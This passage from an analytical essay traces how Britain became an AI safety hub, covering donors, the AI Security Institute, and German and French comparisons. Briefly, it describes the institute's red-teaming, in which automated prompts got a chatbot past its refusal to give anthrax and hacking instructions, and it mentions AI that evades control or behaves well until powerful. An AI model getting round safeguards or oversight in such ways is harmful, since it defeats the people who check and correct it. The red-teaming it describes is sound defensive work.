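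Open Philanthropy also funded UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence because of a person, Stuart Russell. It regarded him as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any mainstream academic of similar seniority. It also thought that a centre at a major university would make AI safety respectable in machine learning and give newcomers somewhere to learn about it. A centre at a well-known university in any country would have these advantages. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

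MIRI, also in Berkeley, was older than FHI but received less from Open Philanthropy. The foundation gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* records a further $3.75m over three years. With the 2016 grant for Russell's centre, this comes to $9.8m, less than the $12.3m that Open Philanthropy committed to FHI in 2018. The comparison overstates Britain's share, since the FHI money also covered biosecurity and the Berkeley total leaves out the $30m that went to OpenAI in San Francisco. It does at least show that an American foundation had no strong preference for American recipients.

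Montreal is the best test of what funding could do in a place with excellent AI research but no established safety group. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4m over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila), a leading university laboratory for machine learning. The funder explained in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) that many of the best young researchers passed through the group of the institute's leader, Yoshua Bengio, so paying for safety research there might draw some of them into the field.

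Bengio's laboratory was already well funded. When Open Philanthropy asked how much more he could use productively on safety, he said $400,000 a year, and two colleagues at McGill University said $200,000 a year between them. Open Philanthropy gave them the full amount. Safety research in Montreal was limited by the number of people ready to do it, while FHI at the time lacked the money to carry out its plans. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers also had doubts about some of Bengio's proposed research, and Open Philanthropy left him free to change direction.

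A commenter on the LessWrong post *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* had found Bengio dismissive of AI safety three years earlier and thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another repeated a rumour that Bengio's student David Krueger was among those pushing for safety work. These comments are weak evidence, but Krueger later set up and led a safety group in Cambridge.

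Later grants continued the connection with Montreal. One paid for postdoctoral researchers and students to work with FHI, and Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* records another $2m over two years. The money produced research and probably trained some people, but for many years it did not lead to separate safety organisations. The only Canadian entry on the 2025 list is LawZero, which Bengio started that year. The list leaves out Mila's own safety researchers, so it understates what the grants achieved in Montreal.

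Donors have tested Germany and France much less. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute made no awards in either country or in Canada. It did give $275,000 to the University of Padua in Italy for work on safety and ethics in collective decisions, $196,650 to the Swiss laboratory where Legg had done his doctorate, and $98,532 to the University of Melbourne. None of these places became a hub, but nobody should expect a single project grant to create one. The institute did not publish a list of unsuccessful applicants, so it is impossible to tell whether researchers in Germany and France applied.

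No donor in this period seems to have offered several million pounds to a country where nobody was already working on AI safety, so the claim that money alone can create a hub is untested. The donors' behaviour suggests they didn't believe that claim. They asked who would do the work, and when the answer was unclear, as it partly was in Montreal, they gave roughly what the researchers said they could use.

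### When a large donor disappeared

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new donor that gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money, announced that it planned to spend at least $100m that year on the long-run future. It seemed ready to match or exceed Open Philanthropy. Beckstead had left Open Philanthropy to run the fund, and MacAskill was an adviser. In November Bankman-Fried's companies went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned and warned that they might be unable to honour many promised grants.

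Some of the damage was in Britain. Effective Ventures, the Oxford charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return the money FTX had given it that year. Open Philanthropy invited organisations that had lost FTX funding to apply to it instead. But it also paused most new commitments in this area while it raised its standards, because it now had to support many more applicants. The field became more dependent on one donor than it had been for years.

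The British hub grew anyway. Apollo Research and the London Initiative for Safe AI both started within a year of the bankruptcy, and together they account for 29 of Britain's technical posts on the 2025 list. The government's AISI, funded by taxpayers, hired even more. By then London had a pool of trained people whom a new employer could hire within months, so the loss of one donor slowed some projects without driving researchers away. If Martin had changed his mind in 2005, there would have been no such pool and no other employer, and Bostrom would have gone back to applying for academic grants.

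## Did the government help create the hub, or arrive once it existed?

The British government gave none of the large gifts that built up FHI and the two Cambridge centres. But by 2025 it was the hub's largest employer, with 75 posts at AISI on the list of organisations, compared with 40 each at DeepMind and GovAI. If it also helped to start the hub, it must have done so without money, for example by listening to researchers.

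### Advice without money, 2014 to 2021

The government began hearing from FHI in 2014, when the institute was nine years old. That year Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, edited an annual report on innovation and risk. Sandberg records that Beckstead and Ord wrote a chapter for it on managing existential risk from emerging technologies. The same year, they joined Bostrom, MacAskill and three others in writing an FHI report on unprecedented technological risks. Both the chapter and the FHI report dealt with new technologies in general.

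Not all the FHI researchers who gave presentations to Parliament worked mainly on AI. Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson worked on biological risks, and Michael Osborne was known for estimating how many jobs automation might replace. Sandberg dates the growth in policy work to the years just before the pandemic, when FHI was at its largest.

In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London published *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. Its eleven authors came from across the hub and included Ord, Haydn Belfield of CSER, and Jade Leung, who had been on FHI's governance team when it started in 2017. Sandberg says that the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech.

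Sandberg also counts it as a success that the prime minister quoted Ord's book at the United Nations that September, but the quotation had little to do with AI. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and borrowed Ord's remark that we are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". He was introducing a speech about climate change, a few weeks before the Glasgow climate conference, and mentioned AI once, as a way to grow more food.

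The government's *National AI Strategy*, published the same month, is better evidence. It says the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" is a term from AI safety research for a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended, so someone in government had evidently been reading that research or talking to the people who did it.

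In the strategy, the government assigned the Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, which would also cover the government's own technical expertise. It also promised to work with national security bodies, the military and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes. These were two of ten actions in the chapter on governance, and neither came with a budget. Most of the others concerned regulation, technical standards and the government's own use of AI.

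A government can help a hub grow just by listening to it. Policy organisations such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience need officials who are willing to talk to them, which may be one reason the older British organisations were so much stronger in governance than in technical research. But the people these officials listened to were already in Oxford, Cambridge and London and had found their own money. If nobody in Whitehall had listened to them before 2021, Britain would probably have had fewer policy researchers, but FHI, CSER and DeepMind's safety team would still have existed.

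### From taskforce to institute in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the risks of AI became a political subject within months. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, argued in a Financial Times essay that a few companies were racing to build "God-like AI" they did not understand, and that governments should slow them down. The government announced its taskforce less than two weeks later. The essay came too late to explain that decision, but it made Hogarth an obvious choice for chair, and he took the post in June.

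In May the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis, met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting, citing two people who knew about it. After a polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November and persuaded them to let the taskforce test new models before release.

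Sunak later traced the institute to this meeting. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalls the three men telling him that progress was surprising even them. Their alarm may have strengthened his resolve, but the taskforce was already a month old by then, so the idea can't have begun at the meeting.

Three weeks after the meeting, Sunak announced at a London technology conference that the companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, though nobody had yet worked out what the phrase meant. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street first asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. These would have let government researchers examine a model's internal workings instead of only typing questions to it. The companies refused. Anyone with the weights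 can run the model, and if Britain got them, other governments would ask too. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface.

If government testers used a company's own computers, its staff could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them while leaving the dangerous behaviour in place. To prevent this, the government and the companies agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves.

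The taskforce also needed people who could design the tests. Its first research director was Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, and Krueger, at Cambridge, helped plan its research. Other recruits came from DeepMind and OpenAI.

The summit took place in November at Bletchley Park. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counts 29 signatories to its declaration, including China. They promised to identify the risks that concerned them all and to build a shared scientific understanding of them, but the declaration was not legally binding. Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

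### What let the government move quickly

The government went from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in about seven months. It could move that quickly partly because the institute was a unit inside a government department. The institute had no power to fine a company or block a product, so the government did not need a new law to create it.

TIME reports that the government modelled the taskforce on its COVID-19 vaccine unit, whose head, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, had reported directly to the prime minister. Hogarth was also an investor with direct access to Downing Street. A British prime minister usually controls a majority in Parliament and can find £100m quickly, while an American president depends on Congress for new money.

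Ministers continued to appoint outsiders. Henry de Zoete, the current director of the AI Security Institute, was an investor and company founder before he became the prime minister's adviser on AI. One of the institute's research directors, Chris Summerfield, runs a laboratory at Oxford, and another, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind. The institute says on its website that it set itself up "like a startup in the government".

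Pay mattered as well. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, far more than most civil servants. The companies offer much more, and many staff turned down packages worth millions. Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares when he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4bn at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900bn. Shares held throughout would have been worth about 225 times as much, before allowing for dilution by later investors.

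Most of these features of the British state already existed in 2014, when Beckstead and Ord wrote their chapter, but no institute followed. The shock of ChatGPT and a prime minister with a personal interest in AI led to one in 2023, and by then there was a pool of specialists within an hour of Whitehall.

The American case suggests that the pool of researchers mattered less than the politics. The United States announced its own institute at about the same time and had far more AI safety researchers to hire, but gave it only about a tenth of the British budget. Without the hub, Sunak could still have founded an institute, but he would have had to recruit most of the experts from abroad, and the taskforce might have taken a year or two to do what it did in months.

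### Did companies or effective altruists capture the agenda?

Critics have accused the government of letting outsiders decide what it should worry about. Some blamed AI companies, arguing that talk of future catastrophe makes their products sound powerful and distracts from the harm those products already do. Others blamed effective altruists, saying that a small network with shared donors and friends had persuaded ministers that human extinction deserved more attention than discrimination or lost jobs.

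The case against the companies rests mainly on the government's weak position. After the quarrel over the weights, officials decided that keeping the companies friendly was more important than confronting them, because the companies could withdraw access. According to TIME, ministers also had reason to avoid a fight because they hoped AI would help a struggling economy. The institute often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property, so outsiders cannot tell how often a company has changed a model because of a test. The institute's researchers do not learn how the companies train their best models.

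The government's links with AI companies have become closer since. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200m in credits for their models. Depending on the two companies for such a large gift will make it harder for the government to criticise them.

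But companies that had captured the institute would presumably have wanted more favourable results. Its staff say they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister to warn of AI that helps to build its own successors, and Downing Street published the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will work on much more capable systems. The companies' influence shows more clearly in the limits on the institute, which can test only the models that companies choose to submit and cannot stop anyone from releasing one.

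The effective altruists' influence is easier to document, most clearly in Leung's career. She went from FHI's governance team to leading OpenAI's, then became the institute's chief technology officer and also advised the prime minister on AI. Ideas from FHI had already reached the 2021 strategy, and donors close to effective altruism had paid for much of the work behind those ideas.

Defenders reply that the government had little choice. Hardly anyone outside this network had spent years on catastrophic risks from AI, so any minister who wanted advice on the subject would have consulted the same people. The institute also hired from elsewhere. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. An intelligence service would be interested in the institute's work on cyberattacks and biological weapons regardless of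 longtermism.

The disagreement is partly about whether the influence was improper. People who knew a subject well persuaded a government to take it seriously, as scientists often do. Critics can fairly object that ministers heard much less from people who study discrimination or surveillance, and it is hard to say how the taskforce would have differed if they had heard more. But this dispute matters little for the origins of the hub, because if effective altruists from Oxford and Cambridge shaped the government's agenda, they must have been there before the government got involved.

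### What the institute added

The government's money quickly exceeded everything the hub had received before. The main sums are these:

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100m | The taskforce and then the institute |
| 2025 | £240m | The institute, which now spends about £66m a year |
| February 2026 | £27m, including money from partners | Grants for alignment research |
| October 2026 | £120m | Further funding for the institute |

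The 2025 figure comes from *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, though the institute gives the same annual budget. The New York Times put the total at £360m in May 2026, £20m more than the sum of the first two rows. The Treasury's announcement does not specify how many years the October money must cover. Even so, the institute's annual budget is about five times FHI's three-year grant of 2018.

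Staff numbers have grown too. The 2025 list shows 50 technical posts at the institute. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, reported more than 100 technical staff in its accounts for 2025 to 2026. The New York Times counted about 100 employees of all kinds, so one of these counts uses a narrower definition, but the technical staff has probably grown by at least half. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. DSIT now puts the total at more than 30.

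The institute also brings people to London who might otherwise have gone to California. Xander Davies, an American who studied computer science at Harvard, leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. The New York Times watched his colleagues attack a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. Their program sent thousands of varied prompts until the chatbot gave a list of materials and instructions. The team took about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT. It reports such weaknesses to the companies so they can fix them.

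The institute's most unusual asset is its access to models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because of the model's ability to find security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. This access gives researchers who want to study the newest systems from outside the companies a strong reason to work in London.

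The AI Security Institute's grants spread the government's effect more widely. In February 2026 it announced 60 alignment projects, funded by partners as well as taxpayers. But the stated aim of the projects is to speed up research around the world, so some of the money will leave Britain.

The 2025 list gives a rough idea of how much the government contributed to the hub. Without the institute, Britain's share of technical posts would fall from 24% to 17%, and its share of non-technical posts from 30% to 26%. Britain would still have 214 posts, many times the total for Germany, France and Canada. The calculation assumes that all the institute's staff would have left the field or the country, although some would surely have found other work in London. But it still counts posts at organisations such as LISA, which opened in London partly because of the government's interest. The government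 enlarged the hub, and its technical research considerably, but Britain would have been ahead of its European rivals without that help.

### A new name and a refusal in Paris

In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the international AI summit in Paris. The British government said the text was too vague about how countries would govern AI together and did too little on national security. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

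Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at Nottingham, sees these decisions as a retreat to please the new American administration. She distinguishes AI security, which protects systems against attackers, from AI safety, which also covers unintended harm. In her account, the institute removed references to "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material. The then technology secretary had questioned whether its staff should be studying bias, discrimination and freedom of speech. She also reports that Britain and the United States proposed a new name for the international network of such institutes, and that the other members rejected it. By February 2026, though, the AI Security Institute was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that no longer includes "safety".

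Rachovitsa is right that the institute dropped subjects that belong to AI safety, broadly defined, but her claim that it now deals only with security is harder to accept. The research areas on its website in late 2026 include whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how to control them if they don't, and whether they could copy themselves or evade human control. These problems can all arise without a malicious outsider. The website also still lists influence on people's opinions and the resilience of society, which she expected it to drop.

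The change of name therefore did little damage to the hub itself, and may even have helped it, because a body concerned with cyberattacks and weapons is easier to defend to a sceptical minister than one concerned with fairness. The change did hurt researchers who work on discrimination and similar harms, and it weakened Britain's claim to speak for a wide group of countries. Britain had brought 29 signatories together at Bletchley, but 15 months later it declined to sign a common text itself.

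### Sunak, Starmer and Burnham

The institute has worked under three prime ministers and survived a change of governing party. Labour won the election of July 2024, and under Keir Starmer the institute got its new name and a much larger budget. Andy Burnham replaced him in July 2026, and three months later his chancellor found the extra £120m. In January 2025, TIME suggested that stability might be the institute's main advantage over its American counterpart. Events have supported that view, as the American body has changed its name more than once. It also has about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

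Other governments have copied the British model. In its first-year review, the AI Safety Institute counted ten equivalents in an international network. Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026, after Leung visited its government in 2025. According to published figures, none of these bodies is as well funded as the British institute, and it is not clear that any has attracted a comparable cluster of independent organisations.

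Burnham has spoken more strongly about the risk than either of his predecessors. On 30 November 2026 he read the institute's conclusion to a committee of MPs. Its directors believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He said he would make AI the main goal of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and wanted its leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. His position was the same as, or close to, the argument Beckstead and Ord had made in an adviser's report twelve years earlier.

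Burnham's government has been more cautious about laws. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to back a bill against building superintelligence, and the government called a ban the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

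## Why did no comparable hub form in Germany or France?

In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an institute to study the most advanced AI models. The institute is based on the British AISI, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Germany had promised to support such institutes more than two years earlier, at a summit in Seoul (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). France set up its own institute in early 2025.

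These delays can't explain why Germany and France have no comparable hub, because Britain's was already large when AISI opened. The explanation must lie between 2005 and 2020, when both countries had strong universities and plenty of public money for research but no institute like FHI.

### AI safety in a country of carmakers

German researchers did a lot of work that they called AI safety, and much of it was about cars. The engineering company Bosch, with 93 articles, is the only European firm among the ten companies with the most articles in ETO's broad count. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), by Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, who worked for Volkswagen and the German branch of the parts maker Valeo, is about how an automated car recognises its surroundings and lists "AI Safety" as a keyword. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) is a survey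 of methods for AI safety, and its contributors include staff of Bosch, Continental, Valeo and the Fraunhofer Society, a German network of applied research institutes. It covers the dangers of neural networks in uses such as autonomous driving and mobile health.

The largest effort was KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance"), which ran from 2019 to 2022. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* gives the project's budget as €41m and lists 24 partners, led by Volkswagen and including Bosch, BMW and the Technical University of Munich. FHI's record grant of 2018, also for three years, was little more than a third as large.

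The project dealt with a real problem. Engineers can normally trace a fault in a car to a part or a line of code, but a neural network learns from examples, so nobody wrote the rule that failed. The partners wanted a method for finding weaknesses, measuring and reducing them, and using the results to argue that the car is safe. If a camera system often missed pedestrians in dark coats at night, for example, engineers would measure how often, add more night-time pictures to the training examples or a second sensor to the car, measure again, and put both figures in the file for the authorities. The hard part is deciding what score is good enough. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) notes that in many cases nobody can calculate this, so the industry has to agree on thresholds through common standards.

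Some of the Munich research is more mathematical. Matthias Althoff, who trained in mechanical and electrical engineering, leads a group there that tries to prove that a machine will never enter a dangerous state. One of its tools is the barrier certificate. To prove that a drone will stay out of an airport's airspace, for example, the researchers look for a function B that assigns a number to every state of the drone, meaning its position and speed. B must be zero or less in every state in which the drone might start, and more than zero in every forbidden state. If B also never rises as the drone flies, it stays at zero or less, so the drone never enters the airspace. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), Althoff, Lukas Koller and their co-authors train a neural network to serve as B. They work with whole sets of states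 at once because checking single points would leave gaps. The group also works on reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind specialised in. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about keeping a learning program within limits that the researchers have proved safe.

Such a proof needs an exact description of how the machine moves and of what counts as dangerous. Both are available for a drone, but nobody can yet define every dangerous state of a general-purpose AI that might deceive its makers. The two fields may come closer together, because the British research agency ARIA now funds a programme aimed at mathematical guarantees for advanced AI.

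This gives only limited support to the idea that German safety research grew out of engineering. Munich and Bosch together account for at most 433 of Germany's 2,588 articles, or 17%, and not all of Munich's are about machines. ETO also warns in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the machine learning model that selects the articles sometimes picks wrong ones. That edition, which covers 2018 to 2023, put Britain ahead of Germany. The OECD's rankings offer some support for the idea, placing Germany third in the world for AI research in robotics and automation but only fifth in neural networks. Engineering was probably the best-funded part of German AI safety, but the figures can't show that it was the largest.

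Treating AI safety as an engineering problem gave German researchers clear failures to study, paying customers and a place in industry. The government put €19.2m into a project on AI in automated driving, partly to protect the car industry's lead in the field. A successor, Safe AI Engineering, runs until 2028 with a budget of €34.5m, half of it from the government, according to DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy*. Engineers could spend their whole careers on this kind of AI safety without encountering Nick Bostrom's arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

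### Professors' chairs and public money

German universities give a professor a chair, with a budget and staff who work for that professor. Young academics have long complained about this arrangement. In *Replacing professorial chairs with departments*, Specht, Hof and colleagues (2017), writing on behalf of a group in the Junge Akademie, an academy for early-career researchers, proposed abolishing it. About 82% of academic staff below the rank of full professor have fixed-term contracts, which last 20 months on average. Foreigners may find an academic career harder still. The European University Institute's undated guide, *Germany, Academic Career Structure*, mentions language barriers and a widespread belief that personal contacts matter more than merit.

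Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow when he persuaded Oxford to set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). A German postdoc would have worked for a chair-holder and had less freedom to propose an institute, so the chair system is a plausible obstacle. Insecure jobs alone can't explain the difference, though, because FHI's contracts lasted only two or three years.

The chair system also has an advantage that might have helped. An essay published by the University of Potsdam defends the chair because it comes with permanent funding for a small team, so a professor can choose a problem without first finding a donor. It contrasts this with the merciless pressure on American professors to raise money. If this is right, a German professor who worried about AI catastrophe in 2005 could have put a few people to work on it without an equivalent of James Martin. None seems to have done so. The chair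 system kept outsiders from starting an institute, but the professors who held chairs weren't interested in the subject either.

Germany had money for AI in general. The federal government funded 100 additional AI professorships, and people the OECD consulted considered the programme a success. In September 2023, about a month before the Bletchley summit, the AI researchers who hold Humboldt professorships met in Aachen and approved seven recommendations to the government. These professorships are Germany's most prestigious awards for recruits from abroad. The researchers wanted funding to reflect a broad view of AI that included non-technical disciplines. According to FAU's *AI recommendations for the German government* (2023), they hoped their advice would keep Germany from falling further behind China and the United States.

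Public funders in Germany often ask industry to pay part of a project, as the car projects show. This works badly for research on human extinction, which has no company to pay the rest. But the caution of German public funders explains little of the difference, because British public funders were no less cautious. Until 2023 the British centres got their large gifts from elsewhere. Germany needed a private donor interested in the subject, as Britain had, and didn't find one.

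### Pay and privacy in 2026

Pay rules are a more serious problem for the new German institute than they were for universities in 2005, when nobody was offering philosophers large salaries to study AI. German law normally forbids bodies that depend on federal funding to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the government make the institute a state-owned company and exempt it by law from this ban. The government did something similar for its agency for disruptive innovation, which can also carry over 30% of its annual allocation into later years. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, asks for €100m over the first two years and at least €75m a year afterwards, partly to pay competitive salaries, in its position paper *AI Security Institute* (2026).

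The German government has not yet decided on the institute's legal form. For now the institute has a small core staff in Berlin from two agencies, one for cybersecurity and one that regulates networks and enforces the EU's AI Act. Pralle and colleagues worry that AI companies won't show unreleased models to people who work so closely with a regulator. Britain avoided that problem by giving AISI no power to regulate.

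Germans also disagree about what the institute is for. Bitkom wants it to study threats to national security from the most advanced models, and considers data protection and AI ethics well covered elsewhere. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want it to also cover privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in hiring, hospitals and policing. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, expects this disagreement to continue for some time.

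The state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, so when machine learning spread, Germany already had lawyers, regulators and ethicists with questions to ask about it. DFKI's account of a 2026 conference on safe AI, *IASEAI’2026 Conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI*, starts with algorithms that decide who gets a loan, what news people see and how the police work. Britain had the same debates, and the Ada Lovelace Institute developed alongside FHI's successors, so concern about privacy doesn't necessarily crowd out work on catastrophic risk. A crowded agenda makes it harder to persuade ministers, but it didn't stop a private institute from opening in Berlin.

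### A Berlin group that moved to London

The Effective Altruism Foundation began in Switzerland and worked from Basel and Berlin. At first it campaigned on farm animals, promoted effective altruism in German-speaking countries and raised money from professional poker players. Over time it concentrated on what it called s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and on how advanced AI might cause them. Its researchers worried most about conflict between powerful AI systems. Two systems might threaten each other, as nuclear states did in the Cold War, and one might carry out a threat that was only meant to frighten.

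At the end of 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, with a team of six. According to *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, it wanted to attract and keep staff more easily, and to work with other researchers in London and Oxford. It repeated both reasons in March 2020, when it took the name Center on Long-Term Risk.

The same document explains the foundation's concern about hiring. In 2019 the foundation offered two people jobs in grant-making and operations, but one declined and the other didn't work out. It had $600,000 in a grant fund that it couldn't spend, partly because it had no one to look for projects. It also lacked an experienced research leader, and its study of successful research groups had convinced it that its scattered researchers should be closer together.

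Its workshops outside Germany drew more experienced people than the one in Berlin. The Berlin workshop, in March 2019, was for junior researchers. One near San Francisco two months later brought together 21 people from places such as DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and FHI. A third, near London in November, had both junior and more experienced participants.

The move was expensive. The foundation gave up free office space in Berlin, and its 2020 budget was about $134,000 per full-time staff member. Some supporters objected, and the foundation admitted that it had explained the decision badly. Open Philanthropy awarded it $1m over two years at about the same time, but the foundation doesn't connect the grant with the move. It credits the grant partly to guidelines it had developed with Beckstead on how to write about the far future. Under these guidelines, its writers were asked to present pessimistic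 views with more nuance, and one reader complained that the group had softened its ethics in exchange for money.

The foundation's move from Berlin to London is the nearest thing to a natural experiment in the history of the hub, because the same people ran the same organisation before and after it. They could start a research group in Berlin without British philosophy departments, DeepMind or a friendly government, but they found it easier to staff in London. The experiment is imperfect because the foundation chose to move, and it changed its research and its name within the same few months. The organisation didn't become large in London. *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser* lists a research director and six others in its main research group, and the 2025 list gives it five posts. The move is evidence that an established hub attracts groups from elsewhere, and by 2019 the British hub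 was already 14 years old.

Germany lost more than one small group. Marius Hobbhahn studied for a doctorate in machine learning at Tübingen and then co-founded Apollo Research in London. Leike had left earlier, by way of Canberra. Money left German-speaking countries too. In 2018 the foundation helped German, Swiss and Dutch donors give $2.5m, with a tax deduction, to charities recommended by effective altruists around the world. It estimated that about $400,000 of this would not have been given otherwise. Most of the money presumably went to causes other than AI, but the donations show that Germany had donors who took effective altruism seriously and had few reasons to keep their money at home.

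### Zurich, a German-speaking city under other rules

If German pay scales and chairs had been the main obstacle, Zurich should have done much better. Swiss universities pay well, ETH Zurich recruits most of its professors abroad, and Google has a large office in the city. In the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, Switzerland was a more popular destination than France. Legg had written his thesis at a laboratory in the country's Italian-speaking south.

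Zurich now has an active community, with a shared office of around 15 desks for effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and one or two AI safety events a week in term time. Anthropic and OpenAI have opened research offices in the city. But Switzerland has only 13 posts on the 2025 list, ten of them at a policy institute in Geneva.

Like the Berlin group, one training programme moved to London. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative ran research fellowships in Switzerland until 2024, when it changed its name to Pivotal and held the next one in London. Its directors said the main reason was Switzerland's small network. They expected most mentors to meet their students online in either place, but they wanted the fellows to spend nine weeks among people who did this work, particularly at the London Initiative for Safe AI. They had also learned that a fellowship is a poor way to start a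 hub, because everybody leaves after a season.

The organisation itself stayed in Switzerland, and its directors still hoped to run other projects outside the main hubs. Even so, both German-speaking groups put their researchers in London for much the same reason. They hadn't found enough colleagues, despite Swiss salaries, English-speaking laboratories and good trains.

### France had a laboratory and a strong state

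France looks like a better candidate than Germany. It has produced more winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, than any country except the United States. Meta had a large laboratory in Paris, and French governments are used to funding technologies they consider strategic. But the most influential French people in AI didn't believe in the catastrophe that FHI was studying.

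Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who set up Meta's AI research, was the most famous of them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI as a threat to humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He expected computers to become more intelligent than people eventually, but thought engineers would not build a design they found unsafe. He compared asking how to make such a machine safe today to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. He has also argued that the wish to dominate comes from human evolution and need not accompany intelligence.

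Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a reply to that last point, because it doesn't depend on any wish to dominate. The turbojet comparison is harder to settle. If dangerous behaviour shows up first in weak systems, engineers can correct it as they go, as they did with aircraft. But if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to, they may have no harmless failure to learn from. LeCun's other assumption, that people won't build what they know to be unsafe, also depends on companies being able to stop while their rivals carry on.

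It is hard to say how much LeCun's opinion affected what the Paris laboratory studied. He lived in New York, and Google DeepMind, where nobody reported to him, didn't advertise safety jobs at its Paris office either. These laboratories trained people who went on to start companies. Arthur Mensch, from DeepMind, and two researchers from Meta founded Mistral, France's leading AI developer, in 2023.

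Such views clearly had a hearing in French policy. In September 2023 the government appointed a national commission on AI, whose members included LeCun, Mensch and Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it. In its March 2024 report, the commission predicted neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth and recommended investing about €5bn a year for five years. Most of its 25 recommendations concerned what France might miss out on without more training, data, computing power and capital. Nobody on the commission played the part that Ord and Leung had played in *Future Proof*.

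Mistral also had allies in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Its executives argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the underlying models, because rules on models would burden small European firms while American giants could afford the lawyers. In November 2023, days after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The final law did impose duties on developers of the most capable models, so the campaign only partly succeeded, but it put the French government on the opposite side from the people who might have started a French hub.

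France had its best opportunity to take up AI safety in February 2025, when it held the summit that followed Bletchley and Seoul. The French government called it the AI Action Summit and organised it around five themes, including work, culture and public-interest AI, with safety placed under the theme of trust. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109bn of investment in AI in France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity, and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. Defenders of the French agenda could answer that most governments care more about access to AI than about extinction, and that about 60 countries and organisations signed the statement. These were reasonable priorities for a summit, but they gave researchers on catastrophic risk little reason to move to Paris.

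### Late starts

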